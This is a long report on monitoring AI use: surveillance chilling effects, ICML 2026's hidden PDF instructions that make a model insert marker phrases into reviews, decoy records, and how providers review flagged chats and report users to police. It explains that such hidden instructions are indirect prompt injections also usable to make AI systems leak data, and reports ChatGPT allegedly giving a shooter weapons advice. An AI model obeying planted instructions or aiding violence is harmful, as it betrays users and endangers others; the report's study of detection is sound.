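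Neither study could randomize who learned about the surveillance. In a smaller experiment published in 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a randomly chosen group of her 255 participants that the government monitors online activity. She then asked participants how willing they would be to discuss US air strikes on Facebook. Those who knew of the surveillance and thought it justified were less willing to speak up if they believed others disagreed with them. The experiment measured what people said they would do, and discussing politics in front of friends is quite different from asking a chatbot a question in private.

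People may also get used to surveillance. In *Scientific American*, Cornelius König says that workers may briefly improve under monitoring but tend to return to their normal routines, and he points to growing evidence that police body cameras do not significantly change behaviour in the long run. Penney, however, found that traffic kept falling for more than a year. An employer that measured a new scanner's effect only in the first month could therefore overestimate it or miss a slow decline.

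### What people keep out of chatbots

Chatbot conversations can reveal more than searches, because people explain their problems, try out ideas and describe how they feel. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how people write when others might read their prompts. It surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared an AI subscription, mostly with family, friends or coworkers, and interviewed 36 people. People who share an account can usually see the titles of each other's conversations and open them.

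Many held back as a result. Some changed what they wrote before sending it. One interviewee used more formal and polite language because the others on the shared account could see every detail of the wording. Another wanted a fortune told from a birth date but decided that was too personal to ask there. Others deleted conversations afterwards or used a temporary mode that kept conversations out of the history. Some opened a separate free account for private questions.

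Some of the accounts belonged to employers. A team leader at one company said they kept an eye on its account but didn't really manage it, and that how people used it was beyond a team leader's control. The team leader still deleted everything, in case colleagues thought "she doesn't even know this", and used a free personal account for most private matters. A company that offers a chatbot to help its staff learn would presumably want them to ask questions that show what they don't know.

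Being visible didn't always make people say less. Some interviewees left conversations where others could see them, either to help others learn or to make a good impression. The same team leader sometimes polished the wording of English exercises to make the English look better. An employer that samples prompts may therefore get an unrepresentative sample even if staff don't say less, because the prompts they know others can see may not be typical of what they write elsewhere.

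Song and colleagues also found a small-scale version of the policy verification problem. Most of the rules people described for their shared accounts concerned privacy, and a common one was not to read other people's chats. Yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted doing so. To check whether others were following the rule, users had to look at the conversations they were supposed to leave alone, and some used this to justify peeking. A log of who had opened each conversation would have let them check without reading the text, but opening a conversation often left no trace.

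The findings do not show how common self-censorship is, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts, social media and online university communities, and the interviewees described their own behaviour from memory. The observers were also relatives, friends, colleagues or strangers, not managers who could dismiss them. Some interviewees found it easier to share with strangers than with friends, which suggests that an unknown reviewer at an AI company might inhibit people less than a colleague would. But a reviewer who can close an account or refer a conversation to the police could inhibit them more.

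People withhold information from chatbots even when they do not share their accounts. In a 2024 study, Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and analysed real ChatGPT conversations. Users constantly weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience, and many misunderstood what happened to their data. Some may therefore withhold facts that nobody would have read, and others may disclose facts they wrongly believe to be safe.

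Researchers could test the effect of monitoring directly by telling some randomly chosen users that someone checks their prompts, telling others that the service does not keep their chats, and comparing what the two groups ask. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Detecting even a large effect would require many prompts. Suppose 4 percent of ordinary prompts concern sensitive but permitted subjects, such as health or a dispute with a manager, and monitoring reduces this by a quarter, to 3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 5,300 prompts in each group, and more in practice because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other.

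Researchers would also have to see what people ask when they think nobody is looking. They could randomly choose who gets the notices and ask for chat histories only afterwards, much as Sehgal and colleagues collected histories from Prolific workers. Those who agreed would probably be the people who mind least about others reading their chats, so the experiment might underestimate the effect of the notices.

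Another method is to count the messages people start but don't send, without reading them. In 2013 Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer published a study of 3.9 million Facebook users over 17 days. They recorded whether someone typed at least five characters of a post or comment and didn't share it within ten minutes, but they didn't record the text. By this measure, 71 percent held something back at least once. A browser extension could count abandoned prompts in the same way, before and after an employer announces a scanner. Some people abandon a prompt because they have worked out the answer themselves, so only the change in the count would be informative. The count would also miss anyone who decided not to start typing.

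### Purpose, notice, storage and readers

The 2020 draft by Ravid and colleagues compares the effects of monitoring by the employer's stated purpose. The table shows each correlation with monitoring, followed by its 95 percent interval.

| Stated purpose | Workers' attitudes | Task performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraising performance, preventing losses or raising profit | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.03) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.17) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) |
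| Administration and safety | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| None | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) |

Employees' attitudes were significantly worse when employers monitored for appraisal, loss prevention or profit than for administration and safety, although only three samples covered attitudes to monitoring for administration and safety. A prompt scanner could belong in either group, because an employer might present it as protection for clients and staff or as a way to find out who is careless. The stated purpose made little difference to stress, however, so a good explanation may persuade staff to accept a scanner but do little to reduce their stress.

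According to *Scientific American*, a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelancing platform Upwork also found that the effect of letting people turn off their monitoring software depended on the reason they were given. Top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20 percent when they received permission without any explanation, but it did not fall when they were told the permission was a reward for their impressive output.

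Workers tend to have better attitudes when their employers are open about monitoring. In the 2020 draft, transparency had a correlation of 0.38 with job satisfaction and 0.22 with a sense of fairness. The evidence that it reduces the feeling of invaded privacy was weaker, with a correlation of −0.08 and an interval that included zero. Only two studies had looked at its effect on stress, too few to pool. Kalischko and Riedl list five studies in which a comprehensive announcement reduced the effect of monitoring on stress, but they don't estimate the size of the reduction.

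Telling people that they are monitored can also have a chilling effect. The drop in sensitive searches after June 2013, if the disclosures caused it, came entirely from people learning about surveillance that already existed. An employer that told its staff nothing would avoid this effect until somebody found out, but it would not deter misuse, and in Europe it would probably break the law. A precise notice, such as "We check prompts for client names and card numbers, and nobody sees the rest", might do better than a vague one, such as "we may monitor your use of AI", because it would give staff fewer reasons to avoid other subjects. This is plausible, but confirming it would take the same kind of experiment.

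Who can read the data also matters. In *Who's watching you?*, Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025) asked 886 people to imagine workplaces with different kinds of monitoring. According to a summary from the researchers' university (FAU, *Article published*, 2025), people felt their privacy was more invaded, were more anxious about being evaluated and accepted the monitoring less when managers had access to the data. The social setting of the monitoring had only a limited influence on their reactions. These are responses to imagined workplaces, but access is one of the easier things for an employer to change. An employer could, for example, send flagged prompts to a small compliance team outside the employee's chain of command.

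Giving staff some control seems to help too. In the 2020 draft, people with more say over how and when their employer monitored them had better attitudes (a correlation of 0.24) and a stronger sense of fairness. A scanner that warns the employee and lets her remove the client's name gives her more control than one that reports her without telling her.

Much less is known about storage. Ravid and colleagues found about the same correlation with stress whether employers collected data continuously (0.18) or periodically and passively, for instance by storing it to view later (0.21). None of these studies varied how long the employer kept the data. Song's interviewees deleted conversations and used temporary chats, so the existence of a record clearly bothered some of them, but they could see their history on screen. Employees can't see whether their employer's server keeps a log for a week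 or a year, so a shorter period could affect their behaviour only if they were told about it and believed it.

The least studied feature of monitoring is whether an employer collects data on individuals or only on groups. Ravid and colleagues found two studies that compared more and less individual forms of monitoring, too few to analyse separately. An employer that measures a department's breach rate without recording names holds less information about each person, but there is little evidence on whether its staff would feel less stressed or ask the chatbot more freely.

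## Detecting a breach with markers hidden in documents

An organisation can mark the documents it wants to protect instead of inspecting what people type. A hidden marker is text or a token planted in a document so that a trace appears if someone gives the document to an AI system. People who follow the policy leave no trace, and nobody has to read their prompts. Because the marker is part of the document, it can also work on a private phone or a personal account, which a scanner in the company's tools would miss.

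The best-documented case is the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers and had nearly 18,000 researchers to review them.

### ICML's two policies

ICML gave each reviewer one of two policies on language models. The conservative policy banned them at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. They could upload papers only to services that don't train on the data and that limit how long they keep it.

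Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and they did so for 29 percent of main-track papers (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Reviewers also stated a preference, and half of them accepted either policy. The conference's organisers say that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the conservative one (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*), so the reviewers they later penalised had agreed to the ban.

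To check compliance, the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and copied the answer into the review form, the review usually contained both phrases. The organisers searched each review for its paper's two phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it.

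They flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the conservative policy. These were 1.5 percent of the roughly 53,000 reviews under that policy and about 1 percent of all reviews, including those under the permissive policy. They deleted the flagged reviews. For the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, they also deleted the rest and removed the reviewers from the pool.

Each submission needed one author nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were the nominee for at least one paper. The organisers rejected all 497 of these papers, about 2 percent of submissions.

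### Why false flags are so rare

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah, a co-author, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair. The method relies on the organisers choosing the marker at random, so that it has no connection to what an honest reviewer writes.

Suppose the dictionary has N phrases, and a reviewer who has never used a language model happens to write m of them. The chance that both of the phrases drawn for that paper are among her m is:

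chance of a false flag = m × (m − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

If N is 170,000 and m is 8, the chance of falsely flagging a given review is about 1 in 516 million. Across 53,000 such reviews, the chance of any false flag is at most the sum of the individual chances, about 0.0001. The organisers give the same probability for the whole conference. The value of 8 is an assumption, but even with 20 phrases per review, the chance of any false flag would be about 0.0007.

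Unlike detectors that look for a typical AI style, this calculation needs no assumptions about how people write. Those detectors could repeatedly lead to false accusations against a reviewer whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* also reports that current detectors misclassify reviews written by a person and polished by a model as fully AI-generated, and that none of the improvements it tested was accurate enough for policing peer review.

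Choosing a marker at random is not enough if there are too few possible markers. Rao and colleagues tested three kinds on 10,022 reviews from the 2021 ICLR conference, held before ChatGPT existed. They added 100 AI-generated reviews containing a marker. The markers were a fake citation, which combined one of 9,999 surnames with one of 11 years, a set opening phrase, and a rare technical term. The table shows how many of the 100 planted reviews each kind caught while the chance of any false flag was kept below 1 percent.

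| Marker | Number of possible markers | Average number in an honest review | Planted reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | 109,989 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Opening phrase | 1,200 | 0.01 | 6% |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 4.6 | 0% |

Even with the fake citation, the researchers could not have flagged any review under the Bonferroni correction, the standard way to limit errors across many tests. It divides the permitted 1 percent equally among the reviews, so each could have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of a false flag. The citation was drawn from 109,989 possibilities, so a review that contains any of them has at least a 1 in 109,989 chance of a false flag, which is above that limit.

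Rao and colleagues instead limit the total across all reviews. Before looking at which marker belongs to which paper, they count how often any possible marker appears anywhere. The chance of a false flag is at most:

total appearances of possible markers / number of possible markers

The reviews contained about 420 possible citations, including the 100 planted ones. Dividing 420 by 109,989 gives about 0.4 percent, which is below the limit, so the researchers could flag every review that contained its own paper's citation. When the total is too high, the method sets aside the reviews and markers that contribute most to it until the rest meet the limit. When the markers were technical terms, which appeared in almost every honest review, this left nothing to flag. ICML avoided the problem by using a large dictionary and requiring two phrases instead of one.

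The probability accounts only for phrases that appear by chance. They can also appear for an innocent reason, such as a reviewer finding the hidden instruction and quoting it in a complaint, so a person still has to read each flagged review. That person sees only text the reviewer has already submitted to the conference.

### Why the count is a lower bound

The marker reveals a breach only if the reviewer gives the marked PDF to a model, the model follows the hidden instruction, and the phrases survive into the submitted review. A reviewer who uploads a paper, reads the model's opinion and then writes her own review goes undetected, although she has broken the conservative policy and disclosed an unpublished manuscript. A reviewer who pastes in only her own draft for polishing, which the policy also forbids, goes undetected too.

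Models do not always follow the hidden instruction, but in the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, the marker worked more than 80 percent of the time for most models. If it had worked exactly 80 percent of the time, and every breach had involved copying a model's answer straight into the review, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 990 breaches. The technique also depends on a weakness that AI developers are trying to remove. Outsiders can use the same kind of hidden instruction, known as an indirect prompt injection, to make a company's AI system leak data. A model that resists these attacks better may also fail to follow the instruction that produces the marker.

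Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the marker was easy to get around and was publicly known for almost the whole review period. They say it may catch only some of the most careless uses.

An anonymous survey after the conference suggests that the marker missed most violations. Kim and colleagues excluded the reviewers whom ICML had caught, yet 22.5 percent of the 732 respondents who said they were under the conservative policy admitted using a language model. ICML had caught 506 of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under that policy, or between 4 and 5 percent. If the other reviewers resembled the respondents, about 2,400 more had also broken the rule, and the marker caught roughly one offender in six.

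This estimate is rough because only about 7 percent of ICML's reviewers answered the survey. Winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented, but correcting for this raised the figure only slightly, to 23.3 percent. Some respondents may also have been unwilling to admit a breach, even anonymously. Kim and colleagues ran an AI-text classifier on a sample of reviews, and the results also suggested widespread breaches, though such results are usually uncertain for polished text.

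Reviews under the permissive policy also suggest that the hidden markers miss much AI use. In the survey, 91.5 percent of reviewers under that policy said they had used a language model, but ICML found both phrases in only about 2.9 percent of their reviews. ICML took no action over the reviews containing the phrases. The phrases could have come from a forbidden request to write the review or from a permitted request to polish it in a chat where the reviewer had already uploaded the paper.

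The marker therefore could not enforce the finer rules of the permissive policy, and 36.5 percent of respondents under that policy admitted at least one use that it explicitly banned. The marker also could not show which AI service had received a paper. The organisers had conceded before the conference that they could not realistically enforce the requirement to use a service with adequate privacy terms (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*).

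A flag is strong evidence that a paper went into a model and that some of the output went into the review. A clean result is much weaker evidence that a reviewer complied. If the survey is representative, a reviewer who was not flagged still had more than a one-in-five chance of having broken the conservative policy.

### Objections to the hidden markers

Some researchers object that hidden markers are a form of deception. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts in 2026 to enforce its ban on sharing submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs". Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for the conference, wrote that such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the relationship on which reviewing depends (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, The Transmitter, 2026). The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it could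 not discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective.

ICML had given reviewers some warning. Under its policy, a breach could lead to the rejection of their own papers, and in December 2025 the organisers announced plans to use automated tools to help detect AI use. Neither the policy nor the announcement mentioned hidden instructions in the papers. Reviewers therefore had more notice than a covert check gives, but less than the Strasbourg court looked for in *Bărbulescu*, where it considered whether people had been told in advance about the nature of the monitoring. With more detail, reviewers would have known how to avoid detection.

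The organisers mainly reply that the reviewers had broken a rule they had accepted, and that acting on such breaches protects trust within the field. Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text. He helped invent the method and led its use, so he is not a neutral witness. In the ICML survey, several respondents praised the marker, but many doubted that any rule on language models could be enforced. Nobody appears to have measured whether reviewers now trust the conferences more or less.

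The markers can also harm authors who have done nothing wrong. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden prompts visible. He rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt to influence AI-written reviews, and changed his mind only after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. The committee says it has told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help an author whose reviewer drew the same conclusion as Auer and never asked about it.

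One of the phrases NeurIPS chose was "The claims of the paper", which a reviewer could easily write unprompted. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, said she had found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same in every paper, the calculation that protected honest reviewers at ICML would not apply. However, Shah had shared his method with the NeurIPS team, and the conference may have used safeguards it has not disclosed.

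ICML's penalty also fell on people who had not broken the rule, because every co-author of a paper lost the submission when its nominated reviewer was caught. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allowed all papers by a reviewer who breached the policy to be rejected regardless of merit. The organisers justify the wider system by reciprocity, since authors receive reviews from others and each paper must supply a reviewer in return (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). For other abuses, such as submitting low-quality AI-generated papers, they accept that a group leader could lose papers without knowing of the offence, and urge leaders to work closely with their co-authors.

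Closer supervision is less useful when the breach is in a review. Only the reviewer could see which policy applied to her, and reviewing is confidential, so her co-authors were unlikely to notice a breach. The penalty was also uneven, because the 108 flagged reviewers who were not nominated for an active submission lost their reviews but no papers.

It is hard to justify the rejections by arguing that reviewers' use of language models changed which papers were accepted. ICML randomly moved some papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy to the conservative one, and accepted 27.0 percent of these, compared with 26.5 percent of the others. But this trial did not compare reviewers who followed their policy with those who broke it. A breach also matters to authors who did not want their unpublished work put into a language model, whatever the reviewer's verdict.

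Enforcement also disrupted reviewing. Some papers lost reviews and needed new reviewers, and others were rejected after reviewers had finished reviewing them.

### Decoy records in company files

A company can mark its files by placing decoy records, often called honeytokens, among the real ones. A decoy might be a customer who doesn't exist or a password that opens nothing. Staff have no legitimate reason to use these records, so any use suggests that someone has taken or misused the file.

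The idea is older than chatbots. In 1987 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, tracking an intruder in the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, planted files about a fictitious missile-defence network. A letter later arrived asking for documents that only those files mentioned.

Stoll's decoy worked because someone acted on it. If an employee pastes a file into a chatbot for a summary, usually nobody tries the decoy password in the file or writes to the invented customer, so whether an alert follows depends on the kind of decoy.

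| Decoy | What raises an alert | What happens if an employee pastes the file into a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| False password or API key | Someone tries to use it | Usually nothing, unless an AI agent with access to other systems tries it |
| Unique web address | A program opens it | An alert if the chatbot opens the link |
| Invented customer with a working email address | A message arrives | Nothing, unless the record later reaches someone who writes to it |
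| Unique string listed in the company's prompt scanner | The scanner finds it in a prompt | An alert if the prompt passes through the scanner |

The last kind is the most useful for checking an input restriction. A random string of 20 characters is very unlikely to appear anywhere else, so scanning for it causes almost none of the false alarms that come from scanning for names or trade secrets. But the scanner still misses prompts sent from private phones, so the company loses the main advantage of ICML's marker.

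Decoys are also much better at revealing bulk uploads than single disclosures. Suppose one record in 100 is a decoy. An employee who pastes a single record at random has a 1 percent chance of including one. With 20 records, the chance is about 18 percent (1 − 0.99^20), and with 500 it is over 99 percent. Decoys could therefore have helped reveal a bulk leak like the one at Eindhoven's council, but they would rarely reveal that someone had pasted one client's letter.

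An alert doesn't necessarily identify anyone. A unique web address can show that a program opened a link from a certain file, but not who uploaded the file. An ordinary security scanner that opens links may also trigger an alert. To trace alerts to a particular employee's copy, the company could put a different decoy in each one. It would have to keep a list linking decoys to names, but would need to consult it only after an alert.

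Copying ICML's hidden instructions would be riskier, because the company would be planting prompt injections in its own documents. If it also allows an approved AI tool to work with those files, the instructions could interfere with permitted work by putting odd phrases in staff summaries. The phrases would also be harder to find. ICML could search for them because reviewers had to submit their text, but an employee may never show her employer what the chatbot wrote.

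There is little evidence that decoy records reveal leaks to AI tools. No published study appears to have measured how often an alert follows when employees paste decoys into chatbots. ICML's results don't measure this either, because its marker could be detected only when the review came back. A company could test this by asking volunteers to paste files containing decoys into the chatbots its staff use, and counting the alerts. It would need to repeat the test whenever those chatbots changed how they handle links and files.

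## How AI providers detect misuse and when staff read conversations

An AI provider can normally read every prompt, so it doesn't need hidden markers. Large providers usually look for misuse in stages. Software checks conversations and account activity, staff read some of what it flags, and the company then dismisses the case, warns the user, closes the account or reports the user to the authorities.

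### From an automated flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) outlines how the company detects misuse of ChatGPT. Its software analyses what users write and how they behave. It uses classifiers, which score text for signs of a particular kind of misuse, and reasoning models, which can weigh a whole exchange against a written policy. The company also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the hashes of users' files with those of known illegal files. Hash-matching can recognise a known abuse image very reliably, but it cannot detect a newly written threat.

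A message that looks harmless alone can be worrying as part of a series, so OpenAI also considers patterns over time. To do this, a provider has to keep a user's conversations and link them, which is more intrusive than checking each message once and discarding it.

When the software flags an exchange, trained staff read it and the surrounding conversation, and look at the account's past behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, and it may close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. A few cases go to a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

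OpenAI's description leaves out most of the numbers an outsider would need to judge the process.

| Step | What OpenAI describes | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | The types of tool | Thresholds and error rates |
| Human review | Staff training, limited access to user data, confidentiality rules | How many conversations staff read |
| Ban | Closure of linked accounts, a right to appeal | How many appeals succeed |
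| Deeper investigation | "Structured criteria" and advice from mental health experts | The criteria themselves |
| Police report | The "imminent and credible" test | How many reports the company makes |

According to the magazine Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, but it doesn't show the parent the conversation.

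Anthropic's process seems similar. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) describes an arrest report in which Florida investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that a human team reviewed the statements in their case because they were so severe. This is a police officer's summary, and the software may do more than look for phrases. Anthropic also has a team that investigates organised misuse, such as influence operations and scams, and shares intelligence with the authorities when it thinks this is appropriate.

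### A thousand false alarms for each real threat

A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety work told Mother Jones that flagged accounts make up a tiny fraction of activity on ChatGPT, but ChatGPT has so many users that this can still be a lot of people.

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a billion users and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, is planning serious violence. If its software has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it flags 900 of the dangerous users and about a million others. That is roughly 1,100 false alarms for each real threat, or a precision of about 0.09 percent. To reduce this to one false alarm for each real threat at the same recall, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.9 in a million, more than a thousand times lower.

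Human review can remove most false alarms. Suppose staff at each of two further stages pass on 90 percent of the dangerous users who reach them and 1 percent of the innocent ones.

| After this stage | Dangerous users still in the process | Innocent users still in the process | False alarms per real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 900 | 1,000,000 | 1,100 |
| First human review | 810 | 10,000 | 12 |
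| Deeper investigation | 729 | 100 | 0.14 |

Most of the provider's reports to the police would be correct, but its staff would have read the conversations of a million innocent people. At five minutes per person, that would take about 83,000 hours. The provider would also have missed 271 of the 1,000 dangerous users.

The last row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the investigators' mistakes are independent of the reviewers'. Both groups read the same text, so a novelist's violent scene that misleads a reviewer may well mislead an investigator too. If the investigators wrongly confirmed 20 percent of the innocent users referred to them, the provider would report 2,000 innocent people, nearly three for each dangerous one.

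Checking messages one at a time would produce even more flags. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to OpenAI figures that Mother Jones cites. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, it would raise about 2.5 million false flags a day. Providers therefore have good reason to wait for several signals from one account before asking staff to read anything, even though some dangerous users will produce only one signal.

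### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Some staff who reviewed the case debated whether to tell the police, Mother Jones reports, but the company's leaders decided that it did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

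On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI contacted the Canadian police two days after the attack. The public learned of the ban from the *Wall Street Journal* later that month, and Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting. On 26 February, two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's account in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. She confirmed that staff had considered referring the case to the police and wrote that, from what they could see at the time, they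 "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

The letter also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who come back after a ban, but it had missed this account. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for police referrals several months before the letter. The new criteria allow that someone may be dangerous without ever mentioning a target, a weapon or a time. Under these criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

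In November, a second *Mother Jones* investigation alleged that ChatGPT gave the shooter advice about weapons accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack (reported in Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If any of those conversations took place after the ban, OpenAI's checks either missed them or did not lead to a report.

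### Failures to detect and failures to act

OpenAI's software found the first account, and staff read the conversations and disagreed about what to do, so more monitoring would not have changed what happened to it. The company needed a different threshold, or more information about the user from outside ChatGPT.

The police had some of that information. They had gone to Van Rootselaar's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they took guns from the house and later returned them. Those guns were not the ones used in the attack. If OpenAI had reported the chats in June 2025, the police could have considered them alongside the fire and the guns. Mother Jones concludes that it is hard to know whether this would have prevented the shooting, given how many warning signs people had already seen.

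OpenAI failed to detect that the second account belonged to a user it had banned, and more monitoring might have helped. But to link a new account to a banned person, a provider needs something that identifies her, such as a phone number, payment card or device, and has to collect this from every user. A banned user can also move to another company's chatbot, which the first provider can't monitor. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by leaving the person to find an alternative.

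After the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI said it had identified an account believed to belong to the suspect once it learned of the attack. The suspect had asked, among other things, when the student union would be busiest. Many students could ask that innocently, so software would have to connect the question with his other conversations, which included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit that instead alleges a failure to act after detection. The woman suing says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that a safety team reviewed it the next day, but that the company failed to suspend his access or warn the people named in his chats.

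A lower threshold for police reports can correct a failure to act without extra scanning, but it also leads to more reports of innocent people. In the example above, suppose looser criteria led investigators to confirm 95 percent of the dangerous users whose cases reached them instead of 90 percent, and 5 percent of the innocent ones instead of 1 percent. The provider would report about 40 more dangerous people and 400 more innocent ones.

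### Reports to the police in 2026

In the Florida case that Constantin describes, a woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic reported her, and deputies arrested her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a state law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting. The charge concerns the threat itself, so even a conviction would not show that she meant to carry it out.

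The sheriff said the user had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". The sheriff also warned users that "you are never truly anonymous". Wilkins (2026) infers in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she did not know Anthropic's employees could read her chats. A chilling effect would discourage this kind of private writing, including by people who would never threaten anyone.

An earlier report by Anthropic had not led to an arrest or charges by 4 September. On a Friday in August, a user in San Francisco claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company told the police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told the *San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. Brinsa (2026) recounts both cases in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. He objects that Anthropic has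 not published who decides whether to report a user, how quickly they decide or what threshold they apply, but he does not argue that it should have stayed quiet. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic was also judging a threat against its own staff.

OpenAI has also made reports that led to arrests. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a man who repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him. According to the entry, the report plausibly prevented harm. Nobody can know what he would otherwise have done, but a detailed plan against a named person is stronger evidence of danger than a single angry sentence.

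Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police have often responded badly to reports. He still thinks AI companies should be liable if their products encourage harm. When OpenAI announced its referral policy in 2025, Futurism asked how the company would stop people from impersonating someone else and typing threats to send armed police to that person's home. Careful reviewers would miss the deception because the text would contain a credible threat. Other critics feared that officers untrained in de-escalation would respond to mental health crises.

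Many of the Tumbler Ridge victims want companies to report more to the police. Families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, arguing that the company should have told the police when it closed the shooter's account (The New York Times, 2026). The April suits also allege that ChatGPT played a crucial role in the attack (OPB, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police, according to a statement by the province's attorney general (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026).

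OpenAI says it has to weigh the risk of violence against privacy, and that unnecessary police visits can distress users and their families. Its looser criteria suggest it now gives the risk of violence more weight than it did in June 2025.

### Canada's proposed law

British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The federal government introduced its own proposal, Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would require AI chatbot services to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations" and to publish digital safety plans, according to the Government of Canada's summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The summary does not define these measures. In the plans, companies would have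 to describe any protocols for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they alert them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

In early December, the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, which will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

Supporters of regulation had pressed for something like this since February. That month, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, urged the government to immediately bring chatbots under an online safety law. The brief noted that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's conversations several times.

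In March, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argued against that approach in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. Geist compares a prompt to an email, a text message or a search, because usually only the user and the provider see it. Canada's previous online harms bill, which lapsed in 2025, exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, except for child abuse material. Its drafters added these protections after critics warned that an earlier plan would lead companies to watch their users more closely and report too much. Geist would instead require companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

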